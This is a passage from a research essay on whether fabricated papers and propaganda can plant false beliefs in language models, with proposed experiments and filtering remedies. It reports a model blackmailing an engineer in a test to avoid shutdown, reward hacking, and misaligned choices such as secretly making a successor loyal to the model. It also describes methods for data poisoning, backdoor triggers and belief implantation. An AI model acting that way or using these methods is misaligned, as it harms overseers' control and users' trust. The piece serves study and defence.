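### What made the documents effective

Slocum and colleagues also tested which features of the documents mattered. With 500 documents, models seldom adopted the false fact. Belief usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about 1 million to 5 million tokens. At 10,000, belief in the more plausible facts was already high on direct questions, while belief in egregious facts kept increasing with more documents.

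Repeating documents could partly substitute for having more of them. When the researchers kept the amount of training fixed but repeated a smaller set of documents several times, the model's belief in the plausible facts fell only slightly. For one egregious fact, the share of open-ended answers that agreed with it fell from 80% to 50% when the number of different documents dropped from 40,000 to 2,000. Developers who repeat scholarly text during pretraining may therefore strengthen a model's belief in a plausible false claim without adding new papers.

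The variety of the documents affected reasoning more than recall. The researchers kept the total at 40,000 documents but changed how many different prompts produced them. At one extreme, every document paraphrased the same description. Models trained on these paraphrases answered direct questions about the false fact almost as consistently as the other models, but used it much less in related reasoning. Mill papers written from one template may resemble these paraphrases. If so, a model trained on them would learn to repeat a finding more than to reason with it. The variety increases when other writers take up the claim, as the Cureus authors did with bixonimania.

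Slocum and colleagues started with poor documents, some of which contradicted the invented world or referred to the claim only vaguely, and had Claude fix one kind of fault at a time. Making the documents agree with one another and state the claim directly strengthened the model's belief considerably, and much more than making them look realistic did.

In Slocum's experiment, the models believed the claims about equally whether the documents named famous people and institutions, plausible invented ones, or none. The tag in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment did influence training, but it reliably predicted which statements would be useful later, and the names in Slocum's documents did not. Replacing technical terms with everyday language did weaken belief on some tests, though it also made the documents more generic. Slocum's results give no reason to think that a mill paper needs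 a prestigious journal's name to influence training.

The most surprising result was that disclaimers weakened belief in egregiously false claims but had little or no effect on belief in more plausible ones. This was true both of a notice at the top of every document, saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false, and of a longer version that listed the specific false claims. The models could understand the notices, because when asked whether the documents were trustworthy, they easily recognised that they weren't.

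Slocum and colleagues found that one kind of warning did work. They turned the material into conversations that included an instruction to pretend the facts were true. After training on these conversations, the model did not hold the false beliefs when the instruction was removed. The researchers suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers. The same instruction was less effective in a document than in a conversation.

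A "Retracted" watermark on a training copy might therefore do little to stop a model from learning a plausible finding, even though larger models make good use of clear labels in a prompt. This is an inference, because the experiment used no real retracted papers, and its disclaimers differ from a journal's retraction notice. Those disclaimers also had to counteract 40,000 documents that all supported the same claim.

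Across several model families with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, larger models believed the implanted facts at least as strongly as smaller ones. Teaching a model about synthetic document finetuning beforehand didn't protect it either. However, these models were from 2025 or earlier, and the leading models of late 2026 are far more capable.

### Claims in the prompt and claims in the weights

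*Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) more closely compares the effects of false claims seen in training with those of false claims placed in the prompt. It counts an answer as a sign of belief only if the model acted on the claim and never named the prompt as its source, even in its written reasoning. By this measure, an ordinary copy of Qwen3-8B with a false claim in its prompt scored close to zero on tasks that used the claim. The model sometimes went along with the claim, but when it did, it almost always named the prompt as the source.

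For comparison, the researchers trained 25 copies of the model, each on 10,000 synthetic documents asserting a different false fact. These copies presented the false claim as their own knowledge. They were also more likely to maintain it when a user first asked whether they were sure and then told them that authoritative references contradicted it.

Sutradhar and Roger also examined the models' activations with a Jacobian lens, a method that translates activity in a model's middle layers into the words it makes more likely. They measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "incorrect" appeared. In the ordinary model, these words appeared far more strongly when the prompt contained a false fact than when it was empty. In the trained copies, they were mostly absent for the false fact used in training but still appeared for other false facts. The training had therefore changed how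 the model treated one claim without removing its general ability to register falsehood.

This conflicts somewhat with the results from Slocum's standard probe, which classified many prompted falsehoods as true. The two teams used different models and read the activations differently, so how a model represents a false claim in its prompt remains unsettled. They agree that, in its behaviour, a model gives up a prompted claim more easily than one it learned in training.

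Special training can narrow the gap. Sutradhar and Roger finetuned one model on documents about thousands of false facts, each preceded by a statement of its fact, so that the model would treat any new fact in that position as its own knowledge. On simple questions about facts it had never trained on, belief rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after 100 training facts and 86% after 10,000. But this model abandoned its belief under pressure more often than the copies trained on a single fact. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on about 90% of the new facts, but it acted on them without mentioning the prompt at most 20% of the time.

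The main consequence is that a claim from a fabricated paper is harder to trace if the model learned it in training. The model then tends to state the claim as plain fact, whereas a model that retrieves the paper will often cite it, and the reader can look it up. As a side effect, the copies trained on false documents about a single fact became worse at telling real names from invented ones. This may result from such narrow training, and it needn't happen when false documents are a tiny part of a large corpus.

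### A belief that passed the tests

A model can pass most of these tests and still not behave as though it held the belief. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, generated about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find and fix flaws in how tasks are scored. Reward hacking means exploiting such a flaw instead of doing the task. After training on these documents, Llama 3.3 70B described reward hacking favourably, kept this view in debates, and approved of examples of its own cheating.

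The researchers then gave the model coding exercises with faulty tests, which it could pass by cheating, and rewarded it for passing. Models that learn to cheat like this often begin to misbehave in unrelated situations too. Telling the model in the exercise prompts that cheating is acceptable largely prevents this, so a sincere belief that cheating is acceptable ought to prevent it too.

Training on the documents did not have the intended effect. The models trained on them misbehaved more than models that had learned to cheat without them. Their misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across separate training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models. When the documents instead linked reward hacking to ethical positions it had no earlier connection with, they shaped later behaviour as intended. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association much more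 predictably than they can override an old one.

The implanted claim was a judgement about conduct, so the result may not apply to a claim about a molecule. It is still evidence that the belief tests are incomplete. The model believed the claim in the sense used for the fourth premise, since it asserted the claim and used it in related tasks, but the claim did not influence later learning in the way the model's answers suggested it would.

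### How small a dose can matter

In these experiments, false documents made up about half of the finetuning text. In a real corpus, they would be a tiny fraction. Two studies from 2025 tested small amounts in pretraining data.

In a study published in Nature Medicine in January 2025, Alber and colleagues inserted AI-generated medical falsehoods into the Pile, according to NYU Langone, the New York medical centre where the work took place. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* gives the lowest dose that caused detectable harm as 0.001% of training tokens, or one in 100,000. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that harmful answers to prompts designed to draw them out rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard tests didn't change.

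The study is closer to the case of fabricated papers than most, because the inserted text made false medical claims and was mixed in with ordinary documents. The effect was modest, though, and a higher rate of harmful answers doesn't show that the model's beliefs changed, since a model could repeat more falsehoods without relying on any of them in other tasks. The unchanged test scores are a separate concern, because a developer who checked only those would not have noticed a problem.

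In a corpus of three trillion tokens, about the size of Dolma, one in 100,000 tokens is 30 million tokens, or about 5,000 full papers at an average length of roughly 5,900 tokens. Very few genes have that many papers about them, even counting fabricated ones.

The other study, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, suggests that the share of the corpus may be the wrong thing to measure. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested how many documents it takes to plant a hidden response in a model. They trained models of four sizes from scratch with 100, 250 or 500 malicious documents in their data. The documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The experiment involved 72 models, including repeated runs and some variation in the amount of clean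 text.

The team measured gibberish by its perplexity, which rises as the text becomes harder to predict:

perplexity = e^(average loss per token)

The trigger had no reliable effect with 100 documents, but it worked at every model size tested with 250 or more. Larger models trained on proportionally more clean text, so 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens in all, were a much smaller share of their data.

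| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The experiment tested whether a trigger phrase would make a model produce gibberish. Gibberish isn't a claim that a model could believe, so the result doesn't show that 250 fabricated papers can make a model believe a false finding. The phrase was also chosen so that hardly anything else in the data could have taught the model what normally follows it, whereas a false finding about a well-studied gene has to compete with genuine papers on the same gene. Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviour.

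The result does show that a small set of documents can affect a model even when the corpus is large. For a subject that almost nobody else has written about, such as bixonimania, the number of documents may matter more than their share of the corpus.

### Scattered errors and shared errors

The strongest reason to doubt that these experiments apply to paper mills is that their false documents were coordinated. Slocum and colleagues wrote 40,000 documents to support one claim, then revised them for consistency. Mills write for customers who want a publication and mostly don't care what it reports. Their papers cover thousands of molecules, diseases and methods, and many contain no distinctive finding. If the errors in these papers don't consistently favor particular conclusions, they may change a model's answers very little.

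Fabricated results distort an average more when their errors point in the same direction. Suppose 100 papers report how a gene's activity affects survival in some cancer, and the true effect is zero. Forty papers are genuine and find no effect on average. The other 60 are fabricated, and each invents a six-month difference in survival. If half of the fabricated papers report longer survival and half report shorter, the errors cancel and the average over all 100 papers is still zero. If all 60 report shorter survival, the average is a loss of 3.6 months.

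A language model minimizes its expected loss by matching its probabilities to the frequencies in the text, rather than averaging its sources like this. Scattered errors still lose influence, but they do so because the probability is split among them. Suppose the same 100 papers also name the pathway through which the gene acts.

| What the 60 fabricated papers name | Probability of the correct pathway | Probability of the leading false pathway | Most likely answer |
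|---|---|---|---|
| 20 different pathways, three papers each | 40% | 3% | Correct |
| The same false pathway | 40% | 60% | False |

The correct pathway has the same probability in both cases, but a model that gives its most likely answer is right in only one of them.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether models also have some preference for the truth beyond matching frequencies. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In some collections the wrong solutions contained random errors. In others they all followed one consistent false rule. The measure was

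share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + total P of all possible wrong solutions)

where P is the probability the model gives to a solution. A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training data scores 50%.

In these models, the correct solution had a slight advantage over random errors but none over the consistent false rule. In a model of 86 million parameters, its share was 59.0% with random errors and 48.8% with the false rule, and the small shortfall from 50% came mostly from the length of the solutions. Larger models of up to about 3 billion parameters, trained on a different collection, had shares of about 55–57% with random errors and 49–51% with the false rule.

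Models look much better at finding the truth under a cruder comparison. When Krestnikov compared the correct solution with only the single wrong one from the training data, the 86-million-parameter model favoured the correct one in 87% of pairs with random errors. Much of that apparent preference arose because the wrong solutions split the probability, as in the pathway example. The split still affects what a user sees. When the models wrote out their most likely solution, the model trained with random errors was right 53% of the time, compared with 36% for the model trained with the false rule.

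For coherent errors, models' preferences depended greatly on the balance between true and false documents. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, models preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs. At 80%, they preferred it in 90%. Krestnikov found no preference for the truth on Wikipedia text either, after consistently replacing names, such as changing every "France" to "Japan". The one exception was a false rule that altered only the first multiplication in a problem. Models slightly preferred the truth in that case, and the experiments don't show why. All these models are tiny by current standards.

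### Whether mill papers agree with one another

The objection is therefore right about scattered errors, and the reply to it depends on how often mill papers share the same error. They may do so for two reasons. Positive findings are easier to publish, so a mill that invents a result will usually invent one in which the gene matters or the method works. Mills may also reuse templates, and a template written to show that a molecule promotes tumour growth will produce that finding for every molecule a customer chooses. If most of the fabricated papers on SNHG1 came from such templates, those papers would agree that it promotes cancer, even if their invented details differed.

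Nobody appears to have measured how often mill papers on the same gene or method support the same conclusion, so this agreement is a reasonable guess. In the missing experiment, researchers would train two copies of a model on the literature about one gene, one with and one without the papers that investigators have identified as fabricated, and give both copies the belief tests.

Templates could also create the same error across different subjects. In Krestnikov's experiments, the consistent falsehood was a rule applied to many different problems, and the larger models gave it about as much weight as the truth on problems they had never seen. "The molecule named in the title promotes the cancer" is the same kind of rule. A model that learned it might overstate the importance of a molecule that no mill has published on.

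There are 9,452 retracted and criticised papers on non-coding RNA, which is within the range of 2,000 to 10,000 documents that Slocum's models needed. But Slocum's documents made up half of the training text, and each one promoted the same claim. The papers on non-coding RNA discuss many different molecules, and some are probably sound. A large corpus would also contain thousands of genuine papers on the subject.

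Fabricated papers on a single obscure gene might contain too little text for a model to form any belief from them. If 100 of about 150 papers on SNHG1 and cancer were fabricated, their full text would total some 590,000 tokens, fewer than Slocum's models needed even with concentrated training. If a model did learn something from the papers, though, it might favor the false claims, because fabricated papers would outnumber genuine ones by two to one. In Krestnikov's experiments, a smaller majority was enough to make the models prefer a coherent falsehood.

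## Whether models' answers on AI safety and governance are distorted

Nobody appears to have measured whether fabricated literature changes models' answers about AI safety or governance. The fifth premise therefore rests on inference from related research, and the strength of that inference depends on the question a user asks.

### Facts, estimates and policy judgements

Some questions have answers that can be looked up, such as what a law requires or what an experiment found. A fabricated document could replace the right answer with a wrong one, or supply an answer where no real study exists. Gracia's test on corrected EU laws showed that models already make mistakes on such questions. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) describes a small open model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, that answered confidently without properly accounting for a later correction or retraction.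 Neither result shows that a fabricated document caused the mistakes.

Other questions require an estimate, such as how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Nobody can look up the answer, so a model has to rely on surveys, incident reports and arguments. An invented survey or incident could change the estimate, and few readers would notice, because an answer of 13% instead of 10% isn't obviously wrong.

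Policy judgements, such as whether governments should license the largest AI models, depend on facts, estimates and values. An invented finding could change a model's advice without changing its values. For example, if a model accepts a false report that voluntary tests catch nearly every dangerous system, it may be less likely to recommend a law. Policy judgements have no agreed right answer, so the distortion could be revealed only by comparing the model with an otherwise identical one that was not trained on the invented finding.

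### How text about AI affects models' behaviour

The experiment closest to a direct test concerns alignment, meaning that an AI system behaves as its developers intend. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. One version learned from ordinary web text. For another, a filter removed most text about AI, about 9% of the corpus. The last two learned from the ordinary text plus generated documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced a temptation and either gave in or resisted. These documents were written as research papers, news articles or science fiction.

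The researchers then gave each version thousands of scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model has to design its successor, and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. The generated documents covered only some of these scenarios.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios the documents covered | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
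|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Text about AI therefore affects how a model acts when a prompt tells it that it is an AI. But the added documents came to about 5.5 billion tokens, the length of some 930,000 full papers. The corpus had roughly 2,780 documents about misbehaving AI for each scenario they covered, and these raised misaligned choices by only six percentage points in those scenarios and had no effect in the others. A few thousand scattered mill papers would probably have a much smaller effect.

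Finetuning the models into assistants changed the results again. With a standing instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version trained on ordinary text still made misaligned choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the version that had read about well-behaved AI. But the version that had read more about misbehaving AI also did better than the ordinary one. An effect that appears after pretraining may therefore shrink or even reverse before anybody uses the model. Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one training run per version, so they don't know how much the results would vary by chance.

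Anthropic found a related effect in its own models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. They think the model's safety training had not covered such situations, so the model fell back on expectations about AI from pretraining, most likely from science fiction. Training a model on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and stories about admirable AI characters reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In related experiments, the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

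The stories were clearly fictional, so a document can affect a model's behaviour even if the model doesn't take it as fact. The amount of text was also fairly small. Adding about 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens, to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. However, this was concentrated training near the end of a model's development. It is also a hypothesis that science fiction caused the original problem, because Kutasov and colleagues did not retrain Claude without it.

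The two studies suggest that a corpus's contents can change a model's answers on subjects related to AI. They are weaker evidence that fabricated papers could do so, because neither study tested models' answers about AI law, published research or policy, and both used far more coordinated text than paper mills are known to have produced on AI.

### What models say about AI risk

Models give surprisingly similar answers about the danger of AI. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. An earlier survey asked 1,321 AI researchers the same question.

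| | Median | Range of the middle 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 10% | 3.5% to 15.8% |
| AI researchers | 5% | 0% to 70% |

The models answered without web access. Kauk thinks their answers probably reflect both their training data, including published surveys, and developers' choices in finetuning. About 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Asking models to reason for longer barely changed their estimates, which also fits answers learned from text better than answers worked out afresh.

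If models do repeat a few well-known numbers, an invented survey could shift their estimates. It would first have to become well known, which an obscure mill paper probably wouldn't. The training data can't fully explain the estimates, because a typical model's estimate rose from 7.0% for the cheapest models to 13.2% for the most expensive, which tend to be more capable. Kauk proposes training models without the published estimates to see whether the 10% figure persists. That experiment would show whether literature on AI risk affects models' estimates, but it wouldn't show whether fabricated literature does.

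No one seems to have made a comparable measurement of models' views on AI regulation. Even if a survey found that most models favour licensing, for example, it could not show whether they learned this from sound research, fabricated research or the people who rated their answers during finetuning.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

Russian propaganda provides a large natural test of whether publishing false documents in bulk changes chatbots' answers. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes Pravda, a network of 150 websites that republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. It published 3.6 million articles in 2024, spreading 207 false claims, according to NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*. If each article promoted one claim, that would average about 17,400 articles per claim. Slocum's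 experiments usually produced belief with only 2,000 to 10,000 documents.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested ten chatbots on the network's claims. The chatbots repeated the false claims 33% of the time (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*). The test used 15 false stories, according to The Decoder.

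Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) challenged this result in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* They put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok, asking each one four times in each of two countries. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

Alyukov and colleagues also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for choosing obscure ones, and for failing to distinguish answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation. NewsGuard replies to critics that it deliberately simulates three kinds of user: someone asking innocently, someone who already assumes the claim is true, and someone who wants to spread it. It adds that later tests give different results because fact-checks appear and companies update their systems.

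The reply about users is fair for studying how people could misuse chatbots. It is less helpful for measuring distortion, since a chatbot that writes propaganda on request may not treat it as true. Timing could explain part of the gap between 33% and 5%, though less than seven weeks separated NewsGuard's publication from the academics' test. The questions and the choice of chatbots also differed.

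Neither study measured how much the Pravda sites distorted the chatbots' answers, because neither could test the same chatbots on the same questions with those sites removed. The network mostly copies other outlets, so the chatbots might have found many of the claims elsewhere.

All but a few of the 34 answers that cited Pravda responded to narrow questions about details that mainstream news had not covered. Mainly on this evidence, Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the cause was a "data void", a subject on which reliable sources are scarce, and not a successful campaign to influence models. But the two explanations could both be true, because mass publication would have the best chance of working where nobody else has written anything, whether or not the publisher chose the subject for that reason.

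Later tests used different questions and measures, but they broadly support a modest effect on claims that fact-checkers have already covered. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters worked with NewsGuard to ask six chatbots about 15 recent false stories from Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. In NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), 11 chatbots repeated false claims about the news more than 28% of the time.

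Claims from a false source that looks respectable can also get into models' answers without a large network. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that the think tank Demos tested five models on claims from a fake human rights organisation founded by the former leader of the Wagner mercenary group. The models endorsed the claims, repeated them uncritically or presented them as a legitimate part of the debate in 16.6% of answers, and rejected or debunked them in 52%. Some of the models were old or intended for software developers, so the rates may not apply to current consumer chatbots.

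All of these systems could probably have found the propaganda through search. Much less is known about whether models also learn it in training. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages in the web archive Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. The researchers couldn't test whether models had learned from these pages, because the training data of the large open model they used, Llama 3.1 405B, ended in 2023. When given the opening sentence of an older article by the Russian broadcaster RT, the model reproduced the article, which had at least 17 copies in the archive, almost word for word. But it reproduced nothing from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages. The number of archived pages is therefore a poor guide to what a model memorises, and a model that has memorised an article won't necessarily present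 its claims as true.

The evidence on propaganda applies only indirectly to AI governance, because propaganda concerns wars and elections, and fact-checkers follow it closely. Still, that evidence suggests that the volume of false documents matters less than whether good sources answer the same question.

### Why thinly documented questions are more exposed

Suppose 5,000 documents discuss whether people can trick language models into ignoring their safety training, and 40 of them are fabricated. Suppose also that only eight documents discuss how a small country's new AI law treats hospitals, and three of them are fabricated. Fabricated documents would make up 0.8% of the first group and 37.5% of the second, even though the first group contains more of them.

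If a search program fetched five documents at random from the larger literature, the chance of getting at least one fabricated document would be about 4%. In the smaller literature, only one of the 56 ways to choose five documents from eight avoids all three fabrications, so the chance of getting at least one is 55/56, or 98%. In ten of the 56 combinations (18%), the model would receive all three, so most of its sources would be fabricated.

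The fabricated share of all documents is only a rough guide to their influence. Most of the 5,000 documents may not mention the detail a user asks about. If only 60 genuine documents discuss it and all 40 fabricated ones do, 40% of the relevant documents are fabricated. A fabricated report whose title matches the question may also come first in the search results. But if one of the eight documents is the law itself, a careful model should prefer it to the other seven. Three fabrications that contradict one another also do less damage than three that agree.

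Slocum's models had to be trained on thousands of documents, so training on three is unlikely to teach a model anything lasting. A small literature is mainly a risk when models use search to answer questions.

*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), commissioned by the Global Disinformation Index, tested whether Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large would repeat claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets hardly cover, such as the false claim that Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. The models repeated the contested or false claims in about 70% of their answers. Repeating a claim may be harmless if the answer also explains that nobody has confirmed it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it and Mistral in 48%, or about a fifth and a third of all their answers.

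These rates are much higher than those in the tests with better-known claims, but GDI had no comparison group of well-documented questions, so the difference could partly come from the models or the scoring. Mistral was also inconsistent across its eight answers to the Volnoye question, which ranged from finding no evidence of a capture to reporting it as settled fact.

*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study of the 2026 Latvian election, examined 18,263 answers from four AI assistants. Answers in Russian cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states 34.6% of the time, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The assistants cited these sources most often on well-documented subjects, and the Pravda network accounted for only 1% of the citations, so a shortage of good sources isn't the only reason that assistants use bad ones. The answers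 were still generally factual, which fits the idea that a bad source does less harm when the assistant also has good ones.

Many questions in AI governance are thinly documented, because laws are new, technical methods change quickly, and few people write about any one country's rules. There is fairly good reason to think that fabricated documents could distort the answers a model gives to these questions when it searches, if such documents exist and the search finds them. Nobody knows how often both conditions hold.

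### Three imagined cases

In the first imagined case, a think tank correctly reports that models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test, but supports the claim with an invented article. A model that learns from the report or retrieves it will still give the right answer. It might cite the article, which would distort its references but not its claim about AI. It might also overstate the evidence, because the article seems to add another study. The error would matter most to someone who wanted to check the method or cite the article in a legal filing, and would have almost no effect on the ordinary user.

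A fabricated incident could do more damage. For example, a website might falsely report that an AI agent switched off alarms in a hospital and several patients died. Four policy reports might then repeat the story, each citing another. If a model retrieves all five documents, its answers may present the incident as real and give a higher estimate of how common such failures are.

The rise could be large if the model counted the documents as separate evidence. Suppose it starts with a 10% probability that such failures are common, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that a genuine report would be three times as likely if they were common as if they were rare. Then

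new odds = old odds × 3, once for each independent report

One report would raise the probability to 25%. Five independent reports would multiply the odds by 243 and raise the probability to 96%. But all five documents depend on one invention, so the probability should stay at about 10%. Models don't usually calculate like this, and some would trace every report back to the same website. According to NPR, when researchers asked ChatGPT about signatures on a Taiwanese petition, its answer included a note that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. But in Zhang and colleagues' tests of source reliability, GPT-6 Sol's choices hardly depended on whether reports came from independent evidence.

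The last case involves many papers instead of one event. Suppose paper mills sell 50 papers, each reporting that a different method of blocking harmful requests stops 99% of attacks, while 100 honest papers report an average of 70%. Anyone who averaged all 150 would get about 80%, and would expect 20 attacks in 100 to succeed when the true figure is 30.

Fabricated papers could distort a model's answers even if no single paper had much influence, because they would consistently report that newly proposed safety methods work almost perfectly. Krestnikov found that small models learned consistent false rules about as readily as true ones. A model that learned this pattern from the papers might overrate a method that no mill had written about, underestimate the risk of misuse, and advise a regulator that existing safeguards are good enough.

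This is the most worrying of the three cases, because the errors are plausible, point in the same direction and can't be traced to a single document that a fact-checker could refute. It is also the hardest to distinguish from ordinary exaggeration, because honest researchers also have reasons to publish their best results. A model could therefore overstate how well safety methods work even if its training data contained no fabricated papers.

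### The case against concern

A sceptic could reasonably expect the effect on AI safety and governance to be too small to notice. Paper mills sell publications to people who need them for a degree or a promotion, and most known mill papers are about biomedicine. Few customers would ask for a paper on how to supervise an advanced AI system. Prominent sources on the subject, including the texts of laws, reports from leading AI companies and well-known surveys, would also appear many times in training data. A model that does learn something false can also search the web and correct itself.

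The point about mills is probably right for AI safety in the narrow sense. It is weaker for computing in general, where mills have sold many authorship slots on IEEE papers, some of which could concern security or the reliability of AI systems. Fabrication can also happen without mills, as it did with the invented references in South Africa's draft AI policy. A low rate of fabricated findings in writing about AI safety is therefore only a reasonable guess.

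Prominent sources seem to dominate models' answers to broad questions. The models in Kauk's survey agreed closely, as we would expect if they had all learned from the same well-known material. A few mill papers are therefore unlikely to have much effect on a model's general view of AI risk. But prominent sources give little protection on narrow questions, such as how well a little-known safety test works or what a provincial government has proposed, because they may not cover those topics.

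Search helps models handle well-known falsehoods. In NPR's test, chatbots left false stories unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did, although the AI summaries at the top of search pages did so more often. But NewsGuard had already fact-checked every story NPR used. An undetected mill paper has no fact-check or retraction notice for a search to find, and the search may return the paper itself.

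Removing bad sources from search results may not be enough either. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers with those sites in their search results fell from 30 of 34 to one. But the number of answers that agreed with the contested claim hardly differed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. Other sites may have repeated the same claims, though the sample is too small to rule out a benefit from excluding the listed sites.

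The sceptic's objections are therefore probably right for broad questions, including most questions about whether AI is dangerous or whether governments should regulate it. They are much less convincing for narrow factual questions that few documents answer.

### An experiment that would measure distortion

Researchers could test the fifth premise directly by training matched models. They would first collect many papers and reports on AI, flag suspect documents with several detection methods, and have people check the flags so that the test doesn't measure the effect of deleting genuine research.

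The team would train four versions of the same model:

- One version would learn from the whole corpus.
- One would learn from the corpus without the confirmed fabrications, with ordinary text on other subjects in their place.
- One would keep the fabrications but lose the same number of genuine documents on the same subjects, to show what deletion does by itself.
- One would learn from the whole corpus plus thousands of new documents that support a few chosen false claims. If even this version showed no change, the test would be too insensitive to detect anything.

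All four would answer the same set of questions, written before training. Factual questions would cover the wording of laws and the results of experiments that other teams have repeated. Estimation questions would cover quantities that somebody has since counted, such as the number of incidents in a public database in a given year. Half the questions would concern claims in the fabricated documents, and the other half similar subjects that those documents don't discuss. The team could add policy questions, but for those it could only measure changes in the advice, not errors.

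The main result would be the distortion for each false claim, and measuring it would take many questions. If about 10% of answers support a false claim, asking each model 500 questions gives a 95% margin of error of roughly 3.7 percentage points on the difference between two models. With 2,000 questions, the margin is about 1.9 points. These margins assume the two models' answers are independent, and comparing the answers question by question would usually make them somewhat smaller. The researchers should also ask each question several times. In Kauk's survey, averaging five answers raised the reliability of a model's estimate from 0.54 to 0.85, where 1 is perfect.

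They would also have to repeat the training, because two models can differ by chance even if they learn from the same text. Each full run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a type of AI chip, so three runs of each version would take about 240,000 hours. If all the runs shared the first 91% of training, the total would fall to roughly 40,000. But Tice and colleagues found that documents have a larger effect on a pretrained model when they come late in training, so varying the text only at the end would probably overstate the effect of papers spread through an ordinary corpus.

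Testing retrieval would be far cheaper because it requires no model training, and a university group could do it now. The team could give a commercial model two search indexes that differ only in the fabricated documents, and ask the same questions with each. It could also vary the number of genuine documents on each subject, from three or four up to several hundred, to find out how many good sources it takes to outweigh a bad one.

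## What filtering, labelling and source checks can achieve

Developers can act against fabricated papers before, during or after training, or when a model answers a question. Publishers and scholarly indexes already screen manuscripts and record retractions, and some search tools use those records. Most other remedies are experiments or proposals, and none reliably catches a well-made fabrication that nobody has questioned.

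### Removing retracted papers

The simplest filter is a list of papers to leave out. Crossref, a non-profit organisation that registers identifiers for scholarly works, bought the Retraction Watch database in September 2023 and made it free to use. By then, publishers had reported about 14,000 retractions to Crossref, while the database listed 43,000, according to EASE's *Crossref acquires and opens Retraction Watch data* (2023). Allowing for overlap, the two lists contained about 50,000 retractions, so a developer who relied only on publishers' reports would have missed roughly 70% of known retractions.

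Retraction Watch updates the database every working day, according to Crossref's *Retraction Watch* documentation. Each entry gives the reasons for a retraction, so a developer could delete papers with invented data and keep those withdrawn over, say, a copyright dispute. The database also covers corrections and expressions of concern (journals' public warnings about papers in doubt), but less completely.

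A filter has to distinguish retractions from corrections and expressions of concern. Portenoy (2024) reported in *Retractions data update* that the index OpenAlex had marked about 2,300 works as retracted when they had received only corrections or expressions of concern. OpenAlex has fixed the error, but anyone who filtered a corpus with the earlier data could have deleted sound papers.

Neither peS2o nor the ByteDance pipeline that Xu and colleagues describe appears to use retraction records to filter training data. Doing so would take very little effort but would remove few fabricated papers, because journals have never retracted most of them.

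### Excluding journals and flagged papers

A developer could also exclude every journal or publisher with a bad record. Hindawi has retracted 320 of every 10,000 papers, so excluding everything it published would remove about 30 unretracted papers for each retracted one. Some of those 30 may be fabricated too, but many are surely genuine. The rule would also miss mills that spread their papers widely, as Tanu.pro did across 380 journals.

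Classifiers judge papers one at a time, and the harm from using them depends mainly on the false-positive rate, the share of genuine papers they wrongly flag. In tests, the cancer classifier caught about 87% of mill papers, and its false-positive rate was 0.9% on one test set and 4.4% on the other. Suppose a developer has a million papers, 1% of them fabricated, and deletes everything the classifier flags. If the test rates held, the developer would delete about 8,700 fabricated papers, along with about 8,900 genuine ones at the lower false-positive rate or 43,600 at the higher.

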